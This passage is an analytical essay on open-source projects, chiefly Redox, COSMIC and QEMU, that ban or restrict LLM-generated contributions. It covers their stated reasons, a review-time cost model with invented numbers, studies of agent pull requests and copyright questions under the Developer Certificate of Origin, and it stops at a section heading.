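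The main news in May was the port of Xfce, a complete desktop environment popular on Linux. *Xfce ported to Redox OS* (Holwerda, 2026) said that it apparently worked quite well, but *This Month in Redox* (Ribbon and Williams, 2026), the project's own report for May, said that many bugs still needed fixing before anyone could consider it usable. The same month brought large gains in speed. A simple compilation in an emulated machine went from about 2.4 seconds to 0.67, because the file system had begun to keep information about recently used files in memory.

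*Redox gets GTK3, Tcl* (Holwerda, 2026) covers June's changes, including the port of GTK3, a toolkit that many Linux programs use for their windows, menus and buttons. Porting it makes other ports possible. GIMP, which arrived in October, uses GTK3. In July, Redox gained a better installer, which can now download the system over a network, and a new scheduler, the part of the kernel that determines which program uses the processor next.

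In August, Redox gained support for using more than one processor core on ARM chips, which are used in phones and many small computers, according to *Redox runs Qemu, gets multicore support for ARM* (Holwerda, 2026). Reading and writing files also became considerably faster, because the developers gave the file system and the disk driver, which are separate programs in Redox, a quicker way to pass requests to each other. QEMU also began to run on Redox.

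In September, Redox's build system gained support for Clang, a widely used compiler for C and C++. According to Holwerda, people with certain Intel processors could also now plug in an external display while the system was running. In October, Redox gained the official Go compiler and GIMP. The developers also fixed video playback in WebKitGTK3, a browser component, well enough for YouTube to work.

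Volunteers kept adding features and porting large programs through all seven months, which is enough to reject the prediction that a project that turns away AI-generated work in 2026 will stop making progress. It is hard to tell whether they worked faster or slower than before, because the monthly lists are hard to compare when a desktop environment and a fix for a display cable each count as one entry. Ribbon and Williams also open their report with an appeal for donations, so it is unlikely to mention abandoned work or contributors who left.

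### Who did the work, and who paid for it

Redox paid for some of this work through a student programme, the Redox Summer of Code, which had two projects in 2026 and gave each student more than $5,000. Akshit Gaur worked on the scheduler. Gaur's first version let programs take turns, and the second used EEVDF, which tracks how much processor time each program is owed. Among the programs that have had less than their fair share, it picks the one with the earliest deadline. The new scheduler raised the frame rate of a graphics demo by about 200 frames per second. Ribbon and Williams wrote in May that the developers had just merged EEVDF and that Gaur was about to optimise it. *Redox gets installer improvements, merges new CPU scheduler* (Holwerda, 2026) puts the merge in July, but that date probably refers to the later optimisation.

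The other student, Landon Propes, worked on relibc and related parts of the system. Propes had already been contributing to relibc for several months by the end of May, so the programme supported someone who knew the code. Holwerda attributes the scheduler to Google's Summer of Code, a similar but much larger programme. Redox's own report, which is the better authority, attributes it to Redox's programme, which was funded by donations to Redox.

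Redox also pays small amounts to three contributors who are not students. In May, its spending exceeded its monthly donations "by quite a bit", and the developers were using gifts from earlier years to pay for the student projects. NLnet, a Dutch foundation that funds open-source software, is sponsoring a year of work on running Redox inside virtual machines. (NLnet Labs, which has its own LLM policy, is a different organisation.) One part of this work, compatibility with a program called Cloud Hypervisor, was complete by October.

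A few people also do much of the work. Ribbon and Williams credit one contributor, Wildan Mubarok, with at least five of the main items for May: the Xfce port, the faster file system, quicker handling of programs that wait for input, a file browser for the package website and a change to the build tools. Soller did two more. If Mubarok had been away that month, or the student projects had not run, the report would have looked quite different for reasons unrelated to the ban. In a project this small, one person's free time or one grant can change the output more than a contribution rule does.

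### No counts and no known bans

Nobody appears to have published figures on Redox's merged requests, active contributors or newcomers that cover the months before and after March 2026. Anyone could compile them, since the merge requests are on a public GitLab site.

There is also no documented case of a Redox maintainer closing a submission or banning a person under the rule. It may have happened anyway, since neither the maintainer nor the submitter has much reason to publicise a closed merge request. Searching Redox's closed merge requests for links to the rule would probably find any such cases.

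It would be hard to tell how well the ban is working even from a complete list of closures. An empty list could mean that people who use coding agents are staying away, as the developers presumably intended, or that they are submitting the agents' work without a label. A long list would show that maintainers enforce the rule, but also that many people ignore it or haven't read it. The number of unlabelled AI-written patches would answer the question, but nobody can count them reliably.

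### A comparison that would help

Suppose someone did compile the figures and found, to use invented numbers, that maintainers merged 200 requests a month before the ban and 220 a month after it. The increase might have come from the ban, if it saved reviewers' time, or equally from the two students. If other projects' output rose by 30% over the same months because their contributors used agents, Redox's 10% increase would look more like a loss.

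The useful comparison is between Redox and similar projects, some with a ban and some without, over the same months. If the projects without a ban grew at the same rate as Redox before March but faster afterwards, that would be some evidence that the ban slowed Redox's growth. It would help to exclude funded work or count it separately. Comparing each month with the same month of the previous year would also help to account for student programmes, which run in the summer.

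A project that accepts agents' work may merge more changes simply because they take little effort to produce, and then spend the following months repairing them. So besides merged requests, a comparison should include how long a request waits for its first review, how many merged changes the maintainers later undo, and how many first-time contributors come back with a second patch. The last matters most for Redox, because its future depends on some of today's beginners becoming maintainers.

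Gloor lists three other independent operating systems that could go in the group with restrictions: FreeDOS, which doesn't allow AI for writing code; NetBSD, which requires written approval for it; and Haiku, which rejects most LLM output on copyright grounds. Haiku's developers name the person behind individual changes in their monthly reports, such as the one for November 2025 (Haiku, 2025), so a reader could count the project's active contributors each month.

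Gentoo, a Linux distribution that also bans AI-generated content, received 123,942 commits to its main package collection in 2024 and 112,927 in 2025, according to figures carried by LWN. That is a fall of about 9%. In 2025, 377 people outside the core team made 9,396 of the commits. The fall is weak evidence that the ban reduced contributions, because the ban dates from April 2024 and so covered most of that year too. Judging whether 9% is a large fall would also require the same totals from a comparable distribution that allows AI-generated work.

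The group without a ban is harder to assemble. Linux is too large and has too many paid developers to be a fair comparison for Redox, and volunteers have written few small operating systems from scratch. Projects also don't adopt bans at random. If those with the most overworked reviewers are the most likely to adopt them, they may look worse afterwards because of problems that predate the ban. With perhaps half a dozen projects in each group, only a large effect would be detectable.

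### Ported programs and AI-written code

Some people are interested in Redox because they want a computer without AI-written code. Gloor, whose guide is for such readers, expects independent systems like Redox to be "more 'pure'" than Linux distributions because the Linux kernel contains AI-written code. This expectation is reasonable for Redox's kernel, but much less so for the programs people run on Redox, since most come from upstream projects that the ban doesn't cover.

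Upstream projects have different policies on LLM-generated contributions. QEMU and the browser engine Servo, which both run on Redox, have their own bans, according to Open Source Says No. COSMIC had no ban when Soller ported its new system monitor to Redox in May. Its developers stopped accepting LLM-generated content at the start of October, according to Linuxiac's *COSMIC Stops Accepting LLM-Generated Content in Pull Requests* (2026). The monitor may or may not contain such content, but COSMIC contributors could still submit it in May.

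The Rust compiler is a more important case, because Redox can't do without it. Redox's developers maintain their own modified copy, which Soller updated in May to a version from the 24th of that month. In August, five teams in the Rust project adopted a policy on using LLMs in contributions to the compiler's source code repository. Nelson (2026), in *rust-lang/rust is adopting an LLM policy*, explains that people were already using LLMs there before the policy. Some uses were harmless, such as translating messages into English. But Nelson also lists people who submit LLM-generated code among those the policy affects, so some people were evidently doing so. Redox's May copy of the compiler, which predates the policy, therefore probably contains some AI-written code.

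LLM-written code could end up in Redox through Rust's standard library, even if using a compiler that an AI helped to write doesn't make a program AI-written. The Rust compiler's repository also holds this library, a collection of ready-made functions, and the compiler builds the parts that a program needs into the program. Even a kernel uses the most basic parts. If an LLM wrote one of those functions, the Redox kernel would contain a copy of it, although people wrote every line that Redox's own contributors submitted. The same can happen with crates, the packages in which Rust programmers share code. Redox's components use many crates, each with its own maintainers, who may or may not have a policy on LLM-written code.

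A stricter approach is possible. A commenter called tkel, who welcomed Redox's rule on Hacker News, had started to remove "AI-heavy projects" from the software their work depends on. One programmer can do this with a handful of libraries, but Redox has far more ports and crates to check, and would have to check them again at each update because an upstream project can change its policy at any time. Redox would also have to find another Rust compiler or stay on an old version of the current one, but it had to update the compiler in May because some crates no longer worked with the version it had.

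## COSMIC: a ban to save reviewers' time

Redox's developers have given no reasons for their ban, but Jeremy Soller, who leads Redox, has given some for a very similar ban at COSMIC, a desktop environment from his employer, System76. The company released the first stable version of COSMIC on 11 December 2025, after three years of development (Brockmeier, 2025, *Going boldly into the COSMIC desktop environment*). It came as part of Pop!_OS, System76's own version of Linux. Around 1 October 2026, both COSMIC and Pop!_OS stopped accepting content written by LLMs.

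### From disclosure to a ban

Until then, COSMIC required contributors to disclose any use of LLMs and to understand what they submitted. According to Linuxiac, a contributor named Jacob Gkau said in August that the project was already rejecting most large pull requests written by LLMs, especially those that raised copyright questions or would be hard to maintain. Someone who met both requirements could therefore still have a patch rejected, but only after a maintainer had spent time on it.

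The new rule is a checkbox in COSMIC's pull request template, the form GitHub puts in the description field when someone opens a request. Contributors confirm a sentence that begins "I have not included any LLM (also known as AI) generated content" and lists code, comments and descriptions. Pixel Magazine's *COSMIC proíbe código de IA enquanto GNOME discute relatórios* (2026) quotes it in full. Contributors also confirm that they understand their changes, can answer reviewers, have tested the work and certify it under the Developer Certificate of Origin. A maintainer may close a request that lacks the confirmation about LLMs.

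A contributor can hide an LLM's work from Redox by saying nothing, but has to make a false statement to hide it from COSMIC. That requirement probably deters a few people who would have been comfortable with silence, but it doesn't help a maintainer recognise unlabelled AI-written code. For that reason, the developers of Linebender, a group of graphics projects written in Rust, ask contributors not to make such declarations, which they call "redundant and unverifiable", unless someone requests one.

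A checkbox can still save time, because a maintainer can see at a glance who has ignored the template and close their pull requests without reading any code. SymPy, a Python library for algebra, requires contributors to disclose AI use, and its template has a section for naming the tool and the lines it wrote. Benjamin (2026), in *PR descriptions being deleted*, reported that he and another maintainer had closed ten pull requests in one day because contributors had removed the template. Contributors also commonly removed just the part about AI.

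Pop!_OS has a wider rule that covers issues as well as pull requests. It was still in force on 30 November, when Gloor added Pop!_OS to the list of systems that refuse AI-written code. COSMIC's checkbox applies only to pull requests, but COSMIC's code sits in the Pop!_OS account on GitHub, so the wider rule may well cover its bug reports too. OpenNET's *Проекты Pop!_OS и COSMIC запретили приём изменений, созданных через AI* (2026) reports that System76 first included a note allowing people to use AI for research, testing and similar tasks, then deleted it. The deletion didn't forbid those uses, since the rule still concerns only what an LLM generated, but a contributor who found a bug with an LLM's help now has to infer that from the rule.

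The ban has one exception, a collection called cosmic-flatpak. Flatpak packages Linux programs so that each runs in a sandbox, with limited access to the rest of the computer. Outside developers who want to offer an add-on in COSMIC's app store submit a manifest, a short file that points to their code and describes how to package it. They maintain both themselves, and COSMIC's team mainly checks that the sandbox settings are right, which takes about as long whether a person or an LLM wrote the add-on. The exception suggests that System76 is worried about its reviewers' workload, since a company that objected to AI-written code in principle would probably not distribute it through its own store.

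### Soller's reasons

Soller described the extra review work as the main reason for the change, according to Linuxiac. Maintainers had been getting more submissions from first-time contributors who used LLMs. Many were unplanned, and the team rarely accepted them. Soller added that the policy was not meant to oppose AI tools in general. OpenNET, drawing on the same announcement, reports that the team wanted to keep its time for changes from its main contributors and other experienced developers. Neither account includes any numbers, so the size of the extra workload is unclear.

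An older contribution guide for Pop!_OS recommended opening an issue before starting a large feature, so that people could agree on whether and how to build it. When a feature took a month to write, most people had a good reason to ask first. With a coding agent it may take an afternoon, and asking can take longer than writing it. The maintainers then receive a finished but "unplanned" feature, which nobody had decided to add.

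Pixel Magazine suggests another motive, that System76 wants control over its code and distrusts models trained on data of doubtful origin. This is the magazine's own interpretation. Gkau's remark in August shows that some people at COSMIC were thinking about copyright, but Soller's reported explanation is about reviewers.

This is the closest thing to an explanation of Redox's rule that anyone has published. The two rules are also similar, since both cover descriptions as well as code and both mention that people call LLMs "AI". But Soller was explaining COSMIC's decision, more than six months after Redox had made its own. COSMIC is a company's product with paid developers, while Redox depends mostly on volunteers, and other Redox developers may have had reasons that Soller doesn't share. COSMIC also kept its disclosure rule until the autumn, though it might have been expected to adopt a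 ban in March if saving review time had seemed a good enough reason then. Perhaps the wave of submissions reached COSMIC later, or perhaps Redox's developers had another reason.

### When a patch is worth reviewing

Soller's argument concerns time, so it helps to put it in hours. Let p be the chance that a patch turns out to be good enough to merge, v the hours that a merged patch saves the maintainers, and r the hours that a review takes. The average gain from reviewing the patch is then:

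p × v − r

Reviewing is worth the time if p × v > r, or equivalently, if p > r / v.

Suppose a maintainer would need 6 hours to write a change, and 1.5 hours to review it if someone else wrote it. (These numbers are invented, like the others in this calculation.) Then v = 6 and r = 1.5, so the threshold is 1.5 / 6, or 25%. A patch with a 50% chance of being good enough saves the project 0.5 × 6 − 1.5 = 1.5 hours on average.

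Now suppose the maintainer can use a coding agent to produce and check the same change in two hours. A merged patch from a stranger then saves only those two hours, so v falls to 2 and the threshold rises to 75%. The patch with a 50% chance now loses the project half an hour on average. It is as good as before and takes no longer to review, but the maintainer has a faster way to get the same change.

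| Situation | v (hours) | r (hours) | Chance of merging needed | Average result if p = 50% |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Maintainer would write the change by hand | 6 | 1.5 | 25% | +1.5 hours |
| Maintainer would use an agent | 2 | 1.5 | 75% | −0.5 hours |
| Maintainer would use an agent, and also reviews faster with one | 2 | 0.5 | 25% | +0.5 hours |
| Maintainer would use a much better agent | 1 | 1.5 | none is high enough | −1 hour |

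Some maintainers already reason this way. In the contribution guide of Scheduled Work, a software project that otherwise encourages the use of AI, the maintainers ask people not to submit a pull request that took less effort to create than it would take to review. They explain that writing the prompts themselves would be faster than reviewing outside pull requests. Linebender has a similar rule of thumb, that nobody should ask others to read text that took less time to create than it takes to read.

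Better models make it more likely that a stranger's patch is good, which raises p, but they also help the maintainer, which lowers v. With v = 2 and r = 1.5, a patch that is 90% likely to be good enough gains the project only 18 minutes. Once the maintainer can make the change in less time than a review takes, even a perfect patch isn't worth reviewing. Making reviews faster as well would solve this. If an agent cuts both v and r to a third of their original values, the threshold goes back to 25%, though each merged patch then saves less time than before.

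Two of the quantities are harder to estimate than the table suggests. A patch saves v hours only if the maintainers would have made the change anyway. For an unplanned feature, v may be zero, or negative once someone has to maintain it, and then the review isn't worthwhile however good the code is. This explains COSMIC's trouble more simply than bad code does.

Review time also depends on how far the reviewer trusts the author. In *Floating an idea*, a debate among developers of the mapping program QGIS in April 2026, a reviewer described spending about an hour on one LLM-written patch before realising that there was probably a much simpler fix. The reviewer believed that the same patch would have been approved without much thought six months earlier. The hour may have been well spent, since the reviewer found a better solution. But if reviewers are this suspicious of every AI-generated patch,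 r goes up for the good ones too.

### What happened to agents' pull requests in 2025

The best evidence on p comes from AIDev, a dataset of 932,791 pull requests that coding agents opened on GitHub. Its compilers identified them by the agents' accounts, labels and other traces. Most researchers use a subset of 33,596 requests to 2,807 projects that at least 100 GitHub users had starred (bookmarked). OpenAI's Codex wrote 65% of these and Claude Code only 1%, according to *Security in the Age of AI Teammates* (2026). They all predate December 2025, so they come from much weaker models than today's.

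*Why Are Agentic Pull Requests Merged or Rejected?* (2026) covers 11,048 closed pull requests to projects with at least 500 stars. Maintainers had merged 6,774 of them, or 61%. *VeeReview* (2026) cites a 46% rejection rate for bug fixes alone. Using the invented numbers above, a patch with a 61% chance of being merged saves a maintainer who works by hand about 2.2 hours, while a maintainer who has an agent loses about 15 minutes.

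The 61% figure is hard to reconcile with Soller's remark that COSMIC rarely accepted such work. The most likely explanation is that different people were submitting it. *When AI Teammates Meet Code Review* (2026) counts only 1,797 developers behind the 33,596 requests, an average of almost 19 each, so many of them were clearly not newcomers submitting a single patch. GitHub Copilot's agent starts work when a maintainer assigns it an issue, which means somebody on the project wanted the change. The dataset doesn't separate requests that a person asked an agent to make from those that an agent made by itself, and separating insiders from strangers would take a further study. The acceptance rate for strangers' unplanned patches is probably far below 61%.

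*Reviewing Beyond the Change* (2026), which summarises several of these studies, reports that maintainers accepted agents' pull requests less often than people's in the same popular projects. Part of the difference seems to have come from the agents' work itself, or from how reviewers felt about it, rather than from less experienced programmers using agents. In a study that the paper also covers, Watanabe and colleagues compared requests made with Claude Code to handwritten ones by the same people in the same projects, and the Claude Code requests still fared worse.

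The reasons for rejection are closer to Soller's account. Ehsani and colleagues, whom *Reviewing Beyond the Change* also cites, went through rejected requests by hand. Most had failed because reviewers abandoned them, they duplicated other work, or the software no longer compiled or passed its tests. A server can catch the broken builds without taking up much of anyone's time. A short conversation beforehand would usually have prevented the duplicates. Nobody may have had time for the abandoned requests. Larger changes were also less likely to be accepted, as Gkau said of COSMIC.

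There is much less evidence on r. Researchers can measure how long a request stays open, but a request that waits three weeks may take ten minutes to review. In the sample of 11,048, at least one person had commented on 89% of the requests, so somebody had usually looked at them. But Hindi and colleagues found that maintainers closed most rejected requests without commenting on a specific line of code. Either the maintainers read the code and said nothing, or many of the rejections were quick. If many were quick, the average AI-generated request takes less of a project's time than the hour and a half assumed above.

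### Sorting instead of banning

Instead of reviewing everything or banning everything, maintainers can look briefly at each request and review only the promising ones. *Predicting Acceptance and Review Effort in Human and Agent Pull Requests* (2026) tested whether software could do this sorting using only what is known when someone opens a request, such as the description, the size of the change and the project's history. The best models predicted acceptance with an F1 score above 0.95 out of 1. (F1 combines the share of accepted requests that a model identifies with the share of its acceptance predictions that are correct.) They were much worse at predicting how long a request would take to merge or how many comments it would get.

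To see how sorting can help, suppose a project receives 100 AI-generated requests. Twenty are promising, each with a 60% chance of being good enough, and the other eighty each have a 5% chance. With v = 6 and r = 1.5, reviewing all of them saves 96 hours but takes 150, so the project loses 54 hours. A ban avoids that loss. But if the maintainers review only the promising twenty, they save 72 hours and spend 30. Even if sorting takes ten minutes per request, or about 17 hours in total, they end up about 25 hours better off than with a ban.

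The result changes if the maintainers have a good agent of their own. With v = 2, the twenty promising requests save 24 hours but take 30 to review, so the project would lose time even if sorting took no time, and a ban is the better choice. By this reasoning, the case for COSMIC's ban gets stronger as System76's developers get better tools, unless the tools speed up reviewing just as much.

That may be happening in some places. *CodeHealth Predicts the Token Cost of Agentic Code Review* (2026) cites a finding by He and colleagues that automated reviews already outnumber human ones in projects that adopted coding agents. A project that trusts such reviews has a much lower r and little reason to reject AI-generated patches. COSMIC's rule, like Redox's, doesn't appear to stop maintainers from using an LLM to review.

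The very high prediction score also calls for some caution, because the clarity of the text was one of the strongest signals and an LLM can write a clear description of a bad patch. A model may also score well partly by learning which projects merge almost everything. Neither signal would help COSMIC much with a well-written feature it didn't ask for.

### How good the patches are now

Studies that apply maintainers' own standards avoid the problem of who submitted the code. METR (2026), an organisation that evaluates AI systems, had maintainers review patches that agents had written for SWE-bench Verified, a set of real programming problems with automatic tests. According to The Decoder, four maintainers of three Python projects reviewed 296 patches. They would not have merged roughly half of those that passed the tests. The agents dated from mid-2024 to late 2025, and METR stresses that,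 unlike human contributors, they had no chance to revise their work after feedback.

Models have improved a lot since then. The most relevant current test is FrontierCode, with which the company Cognition tries to measure whether a maintainer would merge a model's change. For the first version, in June 2026, maintainers of 36 open-source projects wrote tasks based on their own code (Lu, Pan and colleagues, *Introducing FrontierCode*, 2026). The best model scored 13.4% on the fifty hardest tasks. Cognition's *FrontierCode 2.0* (27 October 2026) describes a harder version with larger changes. More than twenty developers spent over 40 hours on each task.

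A model gets a short description of what to do, much as a human contributor would, and has to work out the rest from the existing code. Cognition then grades the solution against criteria that the developers wrote, using unit tests and other checks. A solution scores zero if it fails any blocking criterion, meaning one over which a maintainer would refuse the change. Otherwise the score is a weighted total. At launch, Claude Opus 5.5 scored highest, at 45.5%, ahead of GPT-6 Astra at 42.8% and Grok 4.7 at 28.6%. Two weeks later Claude Fable 5.2 reached 49.1%, according to Anthropic's *Introducing Claude Fable 5.2 and Claude Mythos 5.2* (2026).

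The real value of p is at least 49.1% and probably higher. Failed solutions score zero and no solution can score more than 100%, so an average of 49.1% means that at least 49.1% of Fable's solutions passed every blocking criterion. If the passing solutions scored 75% on average, about 65% passed. The standard may also be stricter than everyday practice. In 80% of the tasks, the reference solution differs from the change the project merged, partly because Cognition's checks kept finding subtle faults in the originals.

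On the other hand, maintainers chose these tasks, so somebody wanted every change. Many of the submissions Soller described would have failed before anyone assessed the code's quality. Solutions that fail a blocking criterion can also be hard to spot. Cognition tests, for example, whether a model that fixes a bug in one place notices the same bug in similar code nearby. A reviewer who reads only the patch sees a correct fix. To notice what is missing, they have to know the surrounding code or search it, which is the slow part of a review.

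### Large projects under one person's supervision

Some results from 2026 look far better than a score of 49%. In July, Jarred Sumner described in *Rewriting Bun in Rust* how Claude had translated Bun, a program for running JavaScript, from Zig into Rust. The port of about 535,000 lines took 11 days, with one engineer supervising. Anthropic reports that at the payments company Stripe, Claude Fable 5 took a day to make a change throughout 50 million lines of code, which would have taken a whole team more than two months by hand.

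These cases are consistent with COSMIC's experience, because the people at Bun and Stripe had decided they wanted the change, knew the code, and could keep correcting the model until the result was right. They didn't have to work out what a stranger had meant. A port also has an unusually clear target, because the old program shows how the new one should behave. At almost 49,000 lines a day, the engineer can't have read everything closely and must have relied largely on tests and other automatic checks. An insider can accept the risk of not reading all the code closely, but a maintainer has much less reason to accept it for code from an unknown contributor.

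If anything, Bun supports the idea that v is falling. An engineer who can port a whole program in 11 days has little need for a stranger who offers to port one file. The same may be true at System76 if its developers use agents, but its ban makes that harder. The checkbox is in the template for everyone's pull requests, and neither System76 rule, as reported, has an exception for staff. The company can still use LLMs to investigate bugs or test changes, but if its developers follow the rule, they can't use one to write the change in two hours. For them v stays near 6, and a good patch from outside is still worth a lot.

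### Rules that bind only outsiders

A ban meant to save review time would be more consistent if it exempted the project's own developers. Open Source Says No records that Meilisearch does this, refusing AI-generated content only "in external contributions". QGIS debated the same idea, a ban for everyone except core developers.

There are decent reasons for treating the two groups differently. A core developer knows what the project has planned and which parts of the code are fragile, and will probably still be there when something breaks. Colleagues also know how carefully that person checks an agent's work. Maintainers lack this information about strangers. For core developers, then, p is higher, r is lower, and there is less risk that nobody will look after the code.

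A rule like Meilisearch's can't address every worry about LLMs, though. Uncertainty about who owns the copyright in an LLM's output remains when a core developer submits it, and so do ethical objections to how companies train and run the models. A project that bans LLMs for either reason has to include its own developers. Redox's wording makes no exception for maintainers, which is one reason to hesitate to conclude that its ban is purely about review time. But COSMIC's wording makes no exception either, even though Soller's reasons would have allowed one. A single rule is easier to explain, and volunteers may resent seeing employees use tools that they can't.

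The boundary is also harder to draw in a volunteer project. Meilisearch can presumably tell its own team from everyone else. In a project like Redox, someone may contribute for two years without becoming a maintainer, and would count as an outsider under a simple version of the rule. An exception for people with, say, ten merged patches would be fairer, but it would give newcomers a reason to send ten trivial patches.

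### What a project loses with its newcomers

The calculation so far counts each patch separately, which is unfair to first-time contributors. A newcomer's first patch often takes more time than it saves, even without an LLM, because the reviewer has to explain how the project does things. Maintainers accept this because a few newcomers stay and eventually do far more work than it took to teach them.

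In the earlier case, a review loses the project half an hour on average. If a newcomer who stays saves the project 200 hours over the following years, reviewing saves time overall when it persuades more than one newcomer in 400 to stay. If the patch has only a 5% chance of being good enough, the average loss is 1.4 hours and the required rate rises to about one in 140. Both rates are low, so a project that looks only at the patch in front of it could easily turn away people it would have wanted.

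Whether this helps COSMIC depends on how many of these contributors would have stayed, and the published accounts of Soller's announcement don't include a figure. Some who use an agent for their first patch are probably learning their way around and would go on to write code themselves. Others want one feature and will leave once they have it, or they pass the reviewer's questions to the agent and paste back its answers, so the reviewer isn't teaching anyone. One QGIS developer considered the best case, a friendly newcomer who wants to stay and uses AI for help at the start, and still called the contribution "a poisoned gift" because it burdens reviewers.

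COSMIC's ban excludes only what LLMs write, so newcomers who can program can still take part. It does shut out people who have run into a real bug but can't yet write the fix without an agent. They can still report the bug in their own words, and the report may be more useful to the project than their patch. A maintainer with a good agent can often produce a fix quickly, but can't easily find out that an external display stays black on a laptop that nobody on the team owns.

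## QEMU: a ban because the origin of the code is unclear

QEMU is one of the virtual machines in which Redox's volunteers test their changes. Its developers banned LLM-written code in June 2025 for a legal reason. They doubted that a contributor could truthfully certify where such code came from, however good it was. COSMIC's developers, by contrast, refuse LLM-written code because reviewing it takes too much of their time. QEMU's ban lasted until early December 2026, when its developers began to accept small AI-generated changes.

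### How the ban began and ended

Daniel P. Berrangé first proposed the ban in an email to QEMU's developers in November 2023. Berrangé wanted QEMU to "explicitly decline to (knowingly) accept AI generated code", at least until the law became clearer. The proposal said "knowingly" because reviewers have always had to trust contributors about the origin of a patch. But the project could state its requirements and have contributors certify that they met them, which would make any breach the contributor's responsibility.

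A ban with this purpose doesn't need a reliable detector, because the project can show that it took precautions even if someone secretly submits LLM-written code. But it would still have to remove any code that belonged to somebody else, and Berrangé's argument doesn't make that easier.

Markus Armbruster later revived the proposal. A fifth version, QEMU's *[PATCH v5 0/3] docs*, went out in June 2025, and the project adopted the policy that month. In QEMU's *Code provenance*, the developers decline contributions "believed to include or derive from AI generated content", so suspicion is enough to reject a patch. The words "derive from" cover a function that a volunteer has half rewritten from an LLM's draft, a case that Redox leaves open. Contributors can use LLMs for research or debugging if they keep the output out of the patch.

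The same document lets contributors use ordinary software that generates code templates only if the copyright and licensing of its output are clearly defined. LLMs did not meet that condition, and the developers said they might revise the policy once the law was clearer.

Requests for exceptions began within months. In September 2025, Bonzini proposed in *[PATCH] docs/code-provenance* that QEMU exempt mechanical changes, such as renaming a variable throughout a program, where the only creative part is deciding what to change. QEMU then set up an informal process in which contributors could explain on the mailing list what they wanted to use an LLM for. Bonzini wrote in *docs/code-provenance* that an exception would not solve the copyright problem, but would mean that the project was comfortable with a position "that a reasonable contributor could have".

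In May 2026, Bonzini (2026), in *[PATCH v2] docs/devel*, made the broader proposal to allow LLMs for mechanical changes, tests, documentation, and bug fixes of up to 20 lines. Projects that accepted AI-assisted work had not had serious legal trouble, and Red Hat, a large Linux company, had judged the risk acceptable. Bonzini conceded that individual developers don't have a company's legal backing, and that even an unfounded dispute would distract them for a long time. So the draft allowed LLM-written code mainly where the project could easily remove it, and kept it out of core code unless a maintainer agreed beforehand.

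Peter Maydell, another QEMU developer, objected to that last exception. Maydell argued that a maintainer can reasonably accept extra review work on the project's behalf, but that a limit meant to reduce the damage from copied code should be the same for everyone. Michael Tsirkin replied that a maintainer might be able to tell that some code was too specific to QEMU to be a copy. That is plausible for code that connects two parts of QEMU, but less so for a compression routine or a driver, which many other projects also contain.

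The ban was still in place when Open Source Says No checked it on 12 October. On 7 December, OpenNET's *Проект QEMU разрешил ограниченный приём изменений, созданных при помощи AI* (2026) reported that QEMU had replaced the ban with a policy of accepting AI-generated changes under certain conditions. Contributors must mark AI-generated parts with a line beginning "AI-used-for:" and take responsibility for them. QEMU still excludes large changes because its developers haven't reached a consensus on them.

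QEMU became stricter about text at the same time. Bennée (2026) had written in September, in *Bugpocalypse, or reporting bugs in an AI age*, that the project didn't ban LLMs in its bug tracker, although the number of reports had risen sharply since about March. One account had opened 120 seemingly valid issues within minutes, and another report, on a single bug, was almost 4,000 words long. Under the December rules, people must write issues, comments and messages to maintainers themselves and may use an LLM only for corrections, such as to grammar. A contributor can therefore submit a small LLM-written fix but has to describe it in their own words.

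### Can a contributor sign for an LLM's code?

Suppose a volunteer uses a coding agent to write an emulated network card for QEMU, reads every line and adds a sign-off. By signing, the volunteer certifies clause (a), (b) or (c) of the Developer Certificate of Origin (DCO), plus clause (d).

Clause (a) covers work that the contributor created "in whole or in part" and has the right to submit under the project's licence. A volunteer whose agent wrote everything from a one-line request can hardly claim to have created even part of it, but one who designed the device's structure and rewrote half the functions can truthfully claim to have done so. The right to submit the code is harder to establish, because it depends on whether the agent's part contains somebody else's work. The volunteer may believe that it doesn't, but can't confirm this by reading the code.

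Clause (b) covers code based on existing work that, "to the best of my knowledge", has a suitable open-source licence. Someone who adapts a driver from another project can name the project and read its licence. An LLM's output draws on an enormous number of programs, and the volunteer usually has no list of them. The quoted phrase protects people who made an honest mistake about a licence, but it is a poor fit for someone who doesn't know which works are involved.

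Clause (c) covers passing on unmodified code from another person who has already certified it. It doesn't fit code from an agent, which isn't a person and can't certify anything. Clause (d), about the public record, causes no difficulty.

QEMU's developers reached a similar conclusion when they adopted the ban. They wrote in the commit message, which OpenBMC reproduces, that it is "not considered credible" to claim that AI-generated code complies with clauses (b) or (c). They added that companies selling code generators may promise users a free choice of licence, but have a conflict of interest in doing so. They did not mention clause (a), which is the best argument for someone who wants to sign, particularly if that person did much of the work. Bonzini's exceptions also make most sense under clause (a), because in a mechanical change the person has made the only creative decision and the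 LLM has little to copy.

### Whether the code is a copy

Two legal questions affect whether a contributor has the right to submit an LLM's code. One is whether the output copies code that somebody owns, and the other is whether anybody owns the output if it is new. Bonzini wrote in May that opinion seemed to be converging on the view that nobody owns new output, but that unintentional copying remained an open question.

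Copyright protects the way a programmer expresses a method in code, but not the method itself. If there are only one or two sensible ways to write a function, using one of them is unlikely to infringe copyright. Two people may also write the same lines independently, which isn't copying. But an LLM may have trained on the original code, so it is difficult to argue that a close match in its output is a coincidence. In the United States, a person who copies protected code without knowing it can still be liable.

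LLMs sometimes reproduce code from their training data. GitHub studied an early version of Copilot in 2021 and found that about 0.1% of suggestions contained passages that matched the training data word for word. *LiCoEval* (Xu, Gao et al., 2024) tested 14 models and found that even the best produced code "strikingly similar" to existing open-source code in 0.88% to 2.01% of cases. Most of the models also failed to give the right licence for that code, especially when the original was under a licence like the GPL. These rates may not hold for the models of late 2026.

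A rate of 1% is small for one function but not for a large contribution. If each function has a probability q of being a close copy, and the functions are independent, the probability that a patch with n functions contains at least one is:

1 − (1 − q)ⁿ

| Functions in the patch | If q = 0.1% | If q = 1% |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.1% | 1% |
| 20 | 2% | 18% |
| 200 | 18% | 87% |

The two rates roughly match those in the studies, though GitHub counted suggestions, which may be shorter than a function. The calculation overstates the legal risk, because many close copies are too short or too ordinary for copyright to protect. Copies are probably also more common in well-known algorithms, which would make an unusual part of QEMU safer than the table implies. Still, the calculation supports Bonzini's limit of 20 lines and QEMU's decision to leave large changes out for now.

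Courts have given projects little guidance. Programmers sued GitHub, Microsoft and OpenAI over Copilot in November 2022. By mid-2024 an American judge had dismissed most of their claims, partly because they had not shown that Copilot reproduced their own code identically. The programmers appealed. A Munich court ruled in November 2025 that OpenAI had infringed copyright in song lyrics that ChatGPT could repeat almost verbatim. It held OpenAI responsible for the output, rather than the users who had typed simple prompts. That reasoning may not protect someone who publishes a copied function in an open-source project, because the case concerned lyrics rather than code and the contributor does more than type a prompt.

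### Whether anybody owns it

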